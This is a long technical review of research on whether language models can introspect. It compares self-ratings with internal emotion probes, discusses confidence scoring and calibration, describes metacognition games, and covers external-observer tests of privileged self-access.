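The probes passed two checks. In the first, the researchers steered pairs of responses in opposite directions along a probe, and a separate model picked the intended one in a median of 82% of pairs. In the second, they told each model mid-conversation to respond as happily as possible or in the opposite way, and did the same for the other states. The probe scores differed in the right direction in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31.

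### Before and after the question

The researchers read each probe before the rating question, averaging over the model's previous response, and again after the question, at the token where the model began its answer.

Before the question, the probe explained about 2.0% of the variance in the rating, averaged over the 13 combinations where the association was positive and significant. After the question, it explained about 13.6%, averaged over 19 such combinations. Over all 32 combinations, the averages were 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it.

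| Average over eight models | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the probe before the question | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Association with the probe after the question | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shift in the probe score after the question (standard deviations) | −2.8 | −5.3 | −1.1 | +3.0 |
| Change in the rating under steering (points) | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

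The associations are in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of the probe score, after removing any steady trend over the ten turns. Removing the trend did not hide better agreement between ratings and probes. With the trend left in, 11 of the 32 associations were significantly negative and only seven were significantly positive. Between the first and the tenth turn, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the wellbeing probe score fell by 0.63 standard deviations. The ratings and probe scores for interest and focus also moved in opposite directions.

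Asking the question itself shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations (third row of the table). The control was the token at which the model began its next reply in the original conversation, where nobody had asked for a rating. Questions about the length or formality of the previous response had a similar effect, so the shift seems to come from the request for a rating rather than its emotional content.

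The rating question shifted the probe scores and also scrambled much of their order. The shift alone would do no harm, because if the question lowered every wellbeing score by exactly three standard deviations, a rating could still rank the moments correctly. Probe scores at the start of two successive ordinary replies had average correlations of 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the state. When the first reply answered a rating question, the correlation fell to between 0.00 and 0.17.

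Neither the averaging of probe readings nor the wording of the question explained the weak association between the model's ratings and its state before the question. When the researchers read the probe at a single earlier token instead of averaging over a response, the associations were only 0.02 to 0.14. The usual question asks about "right now", so they also asked how happy the model had felt while writing its last response. This slightly improved the association with the earlier state for three of the four states, but it never exceeded 0.11.

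### Steering the state

To test causal dependence, Martorell and Bianchi steered the model along the probe's direction throughout the conversation, the question and the answer. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the wrong direction in two.

A comparison with random directions makes this result less impressive. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the probe's direction moved the rating more than any of 20 random directions of the same length for three of the four states. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it did so only for wellbeing. For each of the other three states, at least 11 of the 20 random directions moved the rating more than the probe's direction did.

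The timing of the steering also mattered. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, steering only the conversation before the question shifted the probe score over the last response by 9 to 16 standard deviations, but the ratings for wellbeing, interest and impulsivity moved by at most 0.04 points. The focus rating moved by 0.81 points, compared with 2.75 with steering throughout. Steering from the question onwards produced most of the effect of steering throughout for all four states.

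A rating can therefore depend causally on the model's state without measuring the state the researcher wanted to know about. Some models may still have access to earlier states, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed their injections before asking and still found a clear effect on a larger model's answers.

### Which state, and whose

A rating that measures its intended state should correlate most strongly with the probe for that state. This was true in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give about eight. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, for example, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. A more sensitive test compared the strengths of the associations and found that ratings were linked to their own probes slightly more strongly than chance would predict.

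Overlap between the probes explains little of this. Ratings of different states had an average correlation of 0.23, while the corresponding probe scores had correlations of −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it, so the ratings share some variation that the probed states do not.

To test whether the self-ratings were specific to the model, the researchers also asked it how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed, and how "the assistant" seemed, in the third person. The association between a model's rating of itself and its rating of "the assistant" was 0.31 to 0.44, compared with 0.27 to 0.38 for its rating of the user. For focus, the association was stronger with the user than with "the assistant". Some overlap is reasonable, because a cheerful conversation may affect both sides, but a rating that is mostly about the model should differ more clearly from its rating of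 the user.

Larger models did better on some of these measures. Their ratings of themselves and the user were more distinct, and their ratings of different states were less correlated with each other. But the association between the ratings and the state before the question did not grow with model size in either the Llama or the Gemma family.

### Why the two versions disagree

The March version reported much stronger results for the same 3-billion-parameter Llama. Rank correlations between ratings and probes ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, and the probes explained 12% to 54% of the variance in the ratings. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they explained up to about 93%. In the October version, none of the 3-billion-parameter model's four associations before the question was significant, and the largest was 0.06.

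The probe's position cannot explain the reversal, because the March version also compared the ratings with a reading from before the question. The later version's stricter statistics, which remove the trend over turns and differences between conversations, are probably not the main reason either. When Martorell and Bianchi left the trend in, negative associations outnumbered positive ones, and when they compared different conversations at the same turn, the average correlation was still only about 0.1.

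The conversations and the details of the probes could still explain the change in results. The March version used 40 conversations per model, all about everyday topics, and the October version used 100 on a wider range of topics. Another group should replicate the results because they changed so much between the two versions, particularly since both versions rely on probes the researchers built themselves.

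### Measuring the state only after asking

A study that read the probes only after the question would have found the 13.6% and missed the 2.0%. Its correlation would be real, but it would apply to the model's state when it answers, which may differ greatly from its state during the conversation.

There is also a risk of circularity, because the activations at the start of the answer belong to the same computation that produces the digit. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that a probe read there may partly detect the rating the model is about to give. A "wellbeing" probe that responded to the difference between an upcoming 8 and an upcoming 4 would correlate with the rating even if the model had no wellbeing state to report.

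A safer design measures the state before the question is asked and compares it with a copy of the conversation without the question. Concept-injection experiments avoid part of the problem because they don't need a probe to establish the earlier state.

### Whether the rating or the probe is at fault

A weak correlation between two measures could mean that either one is bad. One possibility is that the probe is simply noisy. Psychologists estimate the effect of noise with the formula

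observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

where reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not noise. Any noise in the rating is a fault of the rating, so only the probe's reliability can excuse it. Martorell and Bianchi compared two readings of each probe for the same response, one at its first token and one averaged over its text. The median correlations were between 0.32 and 0.45 for the four states. Taking the lowest figure as a rough estimate of reliability, an observed correlation of 0.10, which corresponds to 1.0% of the variance, would imply a true correlation of 0.10/√0.32 ≈ 0.18. Noise of this size could not hide a strong relationship.

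The probe might also consistently measure the wrong thing, which the formula cannot detect. The instructions used to build the wellbeing probe asked the model to show its happiness or sadness mostly through phrasing and cadence, so the probe may measure the tone of the text instead of a state behind it. A rating could then be a good report of that state but correlate poorly with the tone. Martorell and Bianchi reply that a self-report that fails to track even the affect of the model's previous response is a poor measure. Their reply is convincing if the rating is meant to describe how the model has been coming across, but less so if a model's state can differ from its tone.

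Some of the evidence against the ratings doesn't depend on the probes. Ratings of different states correlate with each other, and ratings of the model correlate with ratings of the user. These correlations suggest that the ratings are at least partly at fault.

### Ratings in published welfare assessments

Anthropic uses self-ratings in its system cards, its published reports on testing new models. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 included self-rated sentiment in its model welfare summary and described the model's view of its circumstances as stable and mildly positive. The newest card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November and also has a welfare assessment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in it.

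As well as collecting ratings from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic used probes for emotion concepts on 450 questions about the model's own circumstances. According to *Emotion Probes*, an online summary of the model's card, Anthropic treats agreement between probes, behaviour and self-reports as modest evidence that all three track something real.

The timing of the probe readings limits what such agreement can show. Martorell and Bianchi point out that, in its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic compared numeric ratings of sentiment with emotion probes read only after the question, and that even then the correlations were at most moderate. The timing matters much more if the ratings are meant to describe the model's state during ordinary use than if the aim is to learn how it responds when someone raises a subject such as its own retirement, since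 the state after the question is then the relevant one. Claude models may also behave differently from the much smaller models that Martorell and Bianchi tested.

Claude's statements about its own reliability do not establish whether its ratings are accurate. In *Claude Opus 5: Model Welfare*, Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5 called its self-reports unreliable 97% of the time, citing its inability to introspect. Those statements are themselves self-reports, and because they hardly ever change, they cannot be used to tell accurate ratings from inaccurate ones.

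Mowshowitz also warns in *Opus 4.7 Part 3: Model Welfare* that developers who rely on self-reports and internal representations of emotion may end up optimising those measures instead of the model's welfare. Such training could make ratings and probes agree more closely without improving the state they are supposed to measure, and their agreement would then no longer be a useful check.

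## Confidence attached to a report

When a model reports its confidence that its state has changed, an experimenter who controls that state can check whether the answer was right. Experimenters can't check a model's happiness rating this way, because nobody knows the correct value. Attaching confidence to a yes/no answer also makes it a graded report.

### Combining an answer with its confidence

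Let c be the model's stated probability that its answer is right. A confidence-weighted score combines the answer and c into one number, the implied probability of a change:

P(change) = c for a "yes"

P(change) = 1 − c for a "no"

A "yes" with 90% confidence gets a score of 0.9, a "yes" with 60% gets 0.6, and a "no" with 90% gets 0.1. Researchers can then rank the trials by this score and calculate the AUROC, as they would with a logit difference.

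The conversion treats a pure guess as c = 0.5, but some prompts define the scale differently. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) told models that the bottom of the scale meant "no confidence", which a model could take to mean a guess. If it does, a "no" with c = 0.2 becomes P(change) = 0.8 and wrongly ranks above a "yes" with c = 0.7. When 0 means a guess, the conversion should be (1 + c)/2 for "yes" and (1 − c)/2 for "no", which gives 0.40 for the "no" and 0.85 for the "yes" here. The prompt therefore has to define what the numbers mean.

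### Discrimination, type-2 discrimination and calibration

The same answers and confidence ratings can be good in one respect and poor in another.

- Discrimination is how well P(change) separates altered trials from sham trials.
- Type-2 discrimination is how well c separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The type-2 AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half.
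- Calibration is whether the stated probabilities match how often the model is right. Answers with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example of two models answering factual questions. The first two rows below adapt it to the detection task, and the third row is invented. Each reporter is as accurate on altered trials as on sham trials.

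| Share right | Confidence when right / wrong | Yes/no AUROC | AUROC of P(change) | Type-2 AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% / 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 80% | 95% / 60% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 50% | 90% / 60% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 75% |

The reporter in the top row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no guide to which of its answers are correct. The reporter in the middle row is overconfident and makes twice as many errors, but every error can be identified from its confidence. In the bottom row, the yes/no answers are uninformative by themselves but become informative when combined with confidence.

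Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. The top reporter gets a perfect score of 0 and the middle one gets 0.16, even though the middle reporter's confidence is more useful for deciding which answers to believe.

A general preference for high or low ratings doesn't affect type-2 AUROC, as *Measuring metacognitive performance* notes, but the difficulty of the task does. Suppose a reporter's evidence follows the equal-spread normal model, its criterion is midway between the two distributions, and its confidence rises with the distance of the evidence from that criterion. Although this reporter uses its evidence perfectly at any difficulty, its type-2 AUROC rises from about 0.66 when d′ is 1 to about 0.80 when d′ is 2, because errors on an easier task mostly come from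 evidence close to the criterion.

Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* defines it as the d′ that would produce the observed type-2 ROC curve if confidence added no noise. Dividing meta-d′ by the d′ of the yes/no answers gives metacognitive efficiency, which is 1 for the reporter just described at either level of difficulty. Efficiency below 1 means the confidence ratings don't reflect some of the evidence behind the answers.

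Meta-d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, as in "Did your computation change?", so it doesn't apply to open questions such as "Who wrote this novel?" An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used the efficiency ratio on open questions. Cacioli withdrew it because, for such questions, its numerator and denominator come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which makes the ratio close to 1 whatever the model does. The replacement measures the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that is removed by knowing the model's confidence. Among four small open models answering trivia questions, this share ranged from 15% to 30%, and the most accurate model had the lowest share.

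### A constant answer with varying confidence

In OWMI, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "no change" on all 94 altered trials and 96 sham trials with a usable answer, so its yes/no answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Its confidence in that answer averaged 0.858 on sham trials and 0.620 on altered trials. Subtracting confidence from 1 gives a mean P(change) of 0.142 on sham trials and 0.380 on altered trials. Scoring each trial by P(change) raises the AUROC to 0.647 (95% confidence interval 0.572 to 0.723).

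Ferrara first calculated this figure as a type-2 AUROC. The two scores are equal because the answer was always "no", which is right on every sham trial and wrong on every altered one. Comparing right answers with wrong answers therefore means comparing sham trials with altered trials. In any such pair, confidence is higher on the sham trial exactly when P(change) is higher on the altered trial. The efficiency ratio can't be computed here because it divides by the d′ of the answers, which is zero.

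The two scores differ once a model varies its answers. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 6 of 90 altered trials and 4 of 88 sham trials. Its type-2 AUROC was 0.587, while its confidence separated altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.571 (confidence interval lower bound 0.503). Ferrara treats this as consistent with the Qwen result but not as independent support for it. In the other six models, confidence did not predict correctness better than chance.

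Qwen's stated probabilities were badly calibrated. The figures above imply an average confidence of about 74%, but only 51% of its answers were right. Its confidence carried some information about the alteration, but "86% sure" can't be read as an 86% chance that nothing had changed.

Qwen's result is the largest of eight, but it is far enough from 0.5 that it would still be statistically significant after a correction for eight comparisons if the 190 trials were independent. However, the trials come from only 24 benchmark questions, each repeated with two random seeds and two timings of the alteration. Ferrara ran the models without random sampling, so repeats of the same sham trial probably gave nearly identical ratings. The confidence interval was calculated as if each rating were independent. If there were effectively only a quarter as many independent ratings, the interval would be twice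 as wide and would reach down to about 0.50.

### Whether an alteration lowers confidence in everything

Qwen's lower confidence might not be specific to the question about change. An alteration may lower a model's confidence in all its answers, as in the shift towards uncertainty that Sridharan found in logit differences. Qwen's confidence that Paris is the capital of France, for example, would then fall too. Because Qwen always answered "no change", any loss of confidence raises P(change) and looks like detection.

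Ferrara calls the direct effect of a disturbance on the words of a report first-order leakage. The alternative is second-order access, in which one part of the computation reads the state of another and the report draws on that reading. A general loss of confidence would be leakage. OWMI includes a method for estimating how much of an effect is leakage by extrapolating the results to alterations so weak that they no longer affect the model's output. Ferrara could not apply the method to the yes/no answers because they barely differed between altered and sham trials. Confidence does differ, so the extrapolation could be more useful for confidence reports.

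A more direct control applies the net signal to confidence. The researcher asks an unrelated question under the same alteration and subtracts the drop in confidence on that question from the drop on the detection question. For Qwen, the drop on the detection question is 0.858 − 0.620 = 0.238. If confidence in the unrelated answer falls by the same amount, the net drop is zero and the 0.647 is no evidence of detection. If it doesn't fall, the whole drop is specific to the question about change. As with logit differences, the unrelated question needs a similar baseline, here about 86% confidence.

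Until someone runs this control, the deflationary reading is at least as plausible as detection. One small result in Ferrara's data also suggests a reaction to general disturbance. Qwen reported a change on about 4% of trials with a random perturbation that disrupted its output about as much as the targeted alteration, but never for the targeted alteration itself.

### The Brier score

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate. The Brier score does this by averaging the squared difference between P(change) and the outcome, which is 1 on altered trials and 0 on sham trials. A perfect reporter scores 0, and one that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

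Reporter A had a hit rate of 20% and no false alarms. It gave no confidence ratings, so the researcher has to assign probabilities to its answers, and its evaluation depends heavily on which probabilities the researcher chooses.

| Reading of A's 200 answers | P(change) for "yes" | P(change) for "no" | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As certainties | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Recalibrated | 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
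| Ignored, always 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If "no" is scored as certainty that the trial was a sham, each of A's 80 misses adds a full point of error, and the score is 80/200 = 0.40, which is worse than always reporting 50%. Yet all 20 of A's "yes" answers were right, and its "no" answers were right slightly more than half the time. Recalibration replaces each answer with the share of such answers that came from altered trials, which is 20/20 for "yes" and 80/180 ≈ 0.44 for "no". The "yes" answers then add no error, and the "no" answers add an average of 0.44 × 0.56 ≈ 0.247 each, so the score falls to 180 × 0.247/200 ≈ 0.22.

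The AUROC is 0.60 under both readings, because recalibration leaves "yes" above "no". The Brier score changes because it mixes two quantities:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is 0.25 when half the trials are altered. Resolution measures how well the answers separate the two kinds of trial, and A's is only 0.028. A's miscalibration is 0.178 when its answers are treated as certain and 0 after recalibration, so almost all of its apparent failure comes from confidence that the researcher attributed to it. Reporter B also scores 0.40 when its answers are treated as certain, but recalibration lowers its score only to 0.24.

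Qwen's Brier score in Ferrara's small validation run was 0.36, also worse than a constant 50% forecast. A model that always answered "no" with 83% confidence would score about the same. Overconfidence alone can produce a poor Brier score, so such a score does not show that the reports lack information.

Recalibration has to use separate trials, or it will fit chance patterns in the data. It also depends on the proportion of trials that are altered. If only one trial in ten were altered, a "no" from A would imply an 8% chance of a change instead of 44%. The prompt should include this proportion, because a model without this information cannot be well calibrated, however good its evidence.

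A tempting way to weight answers by confidence is to add c for each right answer and subtract c for each wrong one. This encourages exaggeration. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score is c(2p − 1), so a reporter with p = 0.7 expects 0.28 if it honestly states 70% and 0.40 if it claims certainty. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when c = p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The same reporter expects 0.21 for honesty and 0.30 for claimed certainty, and lower is better. The choice matters most when developers train a model on the score, because training with the simple weighted rule would push every stated confidence towards 100%.

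### How models use a confidence scale

Even a proper scoring rule can only score the numbers a model writes. Dai and Wang asked six models to answer general-knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68.4% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct. When the researchers raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

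Such bunching produces many ties in a type-2 AUROC and leaves most calibration bins empty. A scale from 0 to 20 gave higher metacognitive efficiency than a scale from 0 to 100 in every model (0.89 versus 0.82 in LLaMA-4-Maverick, for example), while a scale from 0 to 5 gave the lowest meta-d′. But none of these tasks was a choice between two alternatives, so Cacioli's objection to the efficiency ratio applies, and the advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain than the bunching.

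Bunching is also a reason to ask only for "yes" or "no". Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, prefer binary answers partly because people tend to rate their confidence near the middle of a scale. Dai and Wang's models bunched near the top instead, but bunching in either place hides differences between trials.

Park and colleagues asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. They scored the self-reports with d′, counting a "yes" as a hit if the model answered the question correctly and as a false alarm if it got the question wrong. Simple agreement between the two conversations would have been misleading. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement of three commercial models, 90.71%, but the lowest d′, 0.68. It answered 92.68% of the questions correctly, so always saying "yes" would have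 given it higher agreement.

The researchers then trained small open models to make their self-reports match their knowledge. They made random changes to a model's weights, tested the resulting variants on both tasks, and moved the weights towards the variants that did best. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02.

Park and colleagues checked this gain with a graded measure that needed no rating scale. They divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which ranks answers in the same order as the yes–no logit difference. The type-2 AUROC of this measure was 0.601 in the original 3-billion-parameter model and about 0.75 in all three trained Qwen models. Under the equal-spread normal model, the d′ values of 0.29 and 1.02 would correspond to AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.76, so the binary answers lost little information here.

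The binary answers worked because the models used both of them. The 3-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to 18% of questions before training and 51% afterwards. When a model always gives the same answer, as Qwen did in OWMI, the binary report contains nothing to score. Researchers with access to the logits can avoid both constant answers and bunched confidence ratings by asking a yes/no question and recording the logit difference. Without that access, a stated confidence is still worth collecting despite the bunching.

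### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance that its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, without mentioning a further task. Each model later saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know".

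Kumaran compared how well the stated confidence rating predicted that choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was correct. Across eight models, four sets of questions and several prompts, the AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice. Confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens showed no reliable gap between the two. In the four models that answered without a reasoning step, it also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

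A rating could predict a model's choice to give or withhold an answer better than it predicts correctness, even if the rating were only an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, the rating predicts the choice perfectly, but it predicts correctness imperfectly because some answers rated at 90% are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could predict. In the models without a reasoning step, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

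Kumaran concludes that stated confidence largely expresses a readiness to stand behind an answer, but a persistent error would produce much the same results. If a model misjudges its chance of answering a question correctly and still misjudges it when making the choice, the error will predict the choice but not correctness. On either explanation, part of the rating has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

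In introspection experiments, this matters more for calibration than for discrimination. Qwen's lower confidence on altered trials may reflect a weaker commitment to the answer "no change" rather than an estimate of the probability that something had changed. The ratings could then still be useful for ranking trials, but they shouldn't be read as probabilities.

### Choices instead of stated confidence

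Researchers cannot ask animals for a confidence rating, so they let an animal skip a trial when it is unsure. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this approach to language models in two games.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. A model with access to its own confidence should pass its teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman measured the correlation between these decisions and the model's earlier performance on the same questions, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Across 17 models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation was at most 0.3. Where token probabilities were available, their spread over the answer options correlated more strongly with the decisions, with a highest correlation of nearly 0.5.

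Part of the weakness may lie in how models decide whether to delegate. Some rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others relied on misleading signs of difficulty. For example, they delegated questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat its better member.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. It is told that the answer was wrong and asked to choose a different one, so it has to work out what it would normally say. For comparison, Ackerman told models that their answer had been lost and asked them to choose again. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. For most of those that did change them, another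 strategy, such as picking an implausible option or answering more randomly, could explain the result. Three OpenAI models passed every check on both sets of questions.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) had 20 models make two simpler choices after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The main score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate for right ones, which is H − F with errors as the signal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers and scored −1.0, while DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers even though nearly all of them were right.

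These last two models show that a choice depends on a criterion, just as a yes/no answer does. A single choice per question therefore cannot distinguish a model with an extreme criterion from one that is poor at detecting its own errors.

Varying the stakes of a bet could trace an ROC curve without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. If a right answer wins one point and a wrong one loses k points, betting gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. If the model responds to the stakes, each value of k gives another point on the curve. In OWMI, Qwen should refuse more bets on "no change" when its state has been altered. It would also have to keep accepting bets on unrelated answers under the same alteration, because a general loss of confidence would make it refuse those as well.

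## External observers and what each one rules out

A model's self-reports can separate altered trials from sham trials perfectly even when an outsider could have worked out the same answers. If an injection makes a model write gloomy answers, the model can read those answers and conclude that something is wrong, but so can anyone else. To test whether a model has privileged access, meaning a way of knowing its own states that others lack, researchers put the same question to an external observer. The observer may be a person, another model or a classifier, as long as it has no access to the tested model's internal state.

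The argument for this comparison has four steps.

1. A model can give a correct report by using public information, such as the prompt, its own earlier text or general facts about language models.
2. An observer that has the same public information and uses it equally well shows how good a report that information allows.
3. If the model scores higher than this observer on the same trials and under the same scoring rule, it must have used something the observer lacked.
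4. If the observer lacked only access to the model's internal state, the model must have used that access.

The observer margin is the model's score minus the observer's score. A positive margin is evidence of privileged access only if the observer used the public information well and differed from the model only in access. Without a positive margin, even a very high model score may come from public information alone.

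### Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders

Psychologists made this comparison with people long before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. *The limits of introspection*, a later summary, describes one of their experiments. Participants memorised lists of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and then answered questions such as which detergent they liked. They were more likely to name Tide than people who had not seen the words.

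Nisbett and Wilson asked participants which words had influenced their answers, and asked outsiders to guess the same thing. Both groups were near floor at identifying the real influences. The outsiders' guesses did not correlate with the real effects but correlated strongly with the participants' guesses, apparently because both groups applied the same common-sense theory about which words go together.

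A tie between participants and outsiders is stronger evidence against introspective access when both score near the floor than when both score near the ceiling. If the outsiders had been right every time, the participants could not have beaten them, however well they introspected.

A reply, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), objects that similarity between observers' and subjects' answers is a confounded test, because subjects with real access would also agree with observers whenever the observers' theory was true. This objection is weaker for the word lists, because the two groups' shared guesses were mostly wrong, and accurate access would not have produced wrong guesses.

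### What each observer sees

Studies of language models have used several kinds of observer, and a win over each rules out a different explanation.

| Observer | What it sees | What a positive margin rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Another model trained on the tested model's behaviour | The question, plus thousands of examples of how the tested model behaves | The model learned the answer from such examples |
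| A reader of the output | The prompt and the model's answer | The model inferred its state from the style or content of its answer |
| A classifier on the input | The prompt only | The answer follows from the wording of the prompt |
| An unaltered copy of the model | The visible text, without the alteration | The model inferred its state from the text, using skills that other readers lack |

### A model trained on the tested model's behaviour

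*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2025) tested whether models can predict their own behavior. The researchers gave a model a hypothetical prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and asked for a property of the answer it would give, such as the second letter. They then ran the prompt in a separate conversation to check the prediction. Asking for the answer would have been too easy, because the model could have ignored the word "suppose" and answered the prompt.

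Without training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on question sets not used in training. They also trained an observer model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model to predict | Its own accuracy | Observer's accuracy | Margin |
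|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 12.8 points |

If one of the two models had been better at the task, it would have won both comparisons. More training did not close the gap either, as GPT-4o levelled off at 35.2% as an observer of Llama after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, beat its observers by only 0.8 points.

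In another experiment, the researchers changed the trained GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. A model that had memorised a description of its old behaviour would have predicted the old behaviour more accurately than the new.

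Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, with some layers working out what the answer would be and later layers reading off its second letter. A different network can't run the same simulation, which would explain the margin. But running a process again is different from inspecting a state that already exists, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the experiments do not separate the two. The trained models also struggled to predict anything that depended on a long answer, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

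### A reader of the output

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks improbable ones more often. In 2025, Comşa and Shanahan asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether their temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature had influenced the sentence and the sentence had influenced the answer.

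Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a self-report can be correct and caused by the state it describes without being introspection. For example, someone could take a sleeping person's temperature and show them the thermometer when they wake up. The person could then correctly report a fever, and the fever would have caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. Without a limit on computation, an outsider could run a full copy of the model and measure whatever they liked.

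Song and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The researchers then compared temperature judgments from the model that had just written a sentence, the same model shown it as a generated sentence, and other models shown it the same way. None beat chance, and the writer had no advantage over the other models.

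The model and the outside reader again tie near floor, which is unsurprising given how temperature works. Temperature acts on the logits after the last layer, so it affects the model's later activations only through the tokens it helped to pick. A reader of the same text therefore has almost all the evidence that the writer has. The experiment shows that a causal link between a state and a report is not enough for privileged access, but temperature was never a promising state to test for such access.

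### A classifier on the input

Some tasks ask a model to predict a label that researchers have computed from its activations. In one by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the prompt contradicts a fact the model knows, for instance by giving evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measure how strongly the model's activations favour the true answer and the false one, and sort each measurement into one of three levels. The model then sees 30 labelled examples and predicts the level for a new case. The researchers took success as a sign that the model monitors its own beliefs.

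Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the same levels from the representations of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. These representations contain no information about how the model handled the conflict.

| Share correct | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
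|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common level | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| The model | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Input classifier | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The classifier matched or beat the model in every column. For the false answer, neither did better than always choosing the most common level. But the training examples were balanced across levels, so they didn't show which level was most common. On a balanced test set, the model was slightly above chance but no better than the classifiers.

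The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the classifiers trained on half of the 900 cases while the model saw 30. A model that scores lower than a better-trained observer may still have some access to its state. But Gemma's score of 0.48 is not evidence of such access if a classifier can reach 0.57 from two names.

Singh and colleagues also tested a task by Ji-An and colleagues, in which the label came from a direction in the activations that separates morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. A model can get this label right by judging the action. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction, so that the direction no longer matched the meaning of the text. The accuracy of two Llama models then fell almost to what they would get by always giving the most common label.

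Singh and colleagues conclude that a fair test needs labels for which the input provides little information and the activations provide a lot. No unaltered model can strictly meet this condition, because the input and the weights together determine the activations. The condition therefore has to be defined relative to an observer with limited computation or access, such as a linear classifier or someone without the weights.

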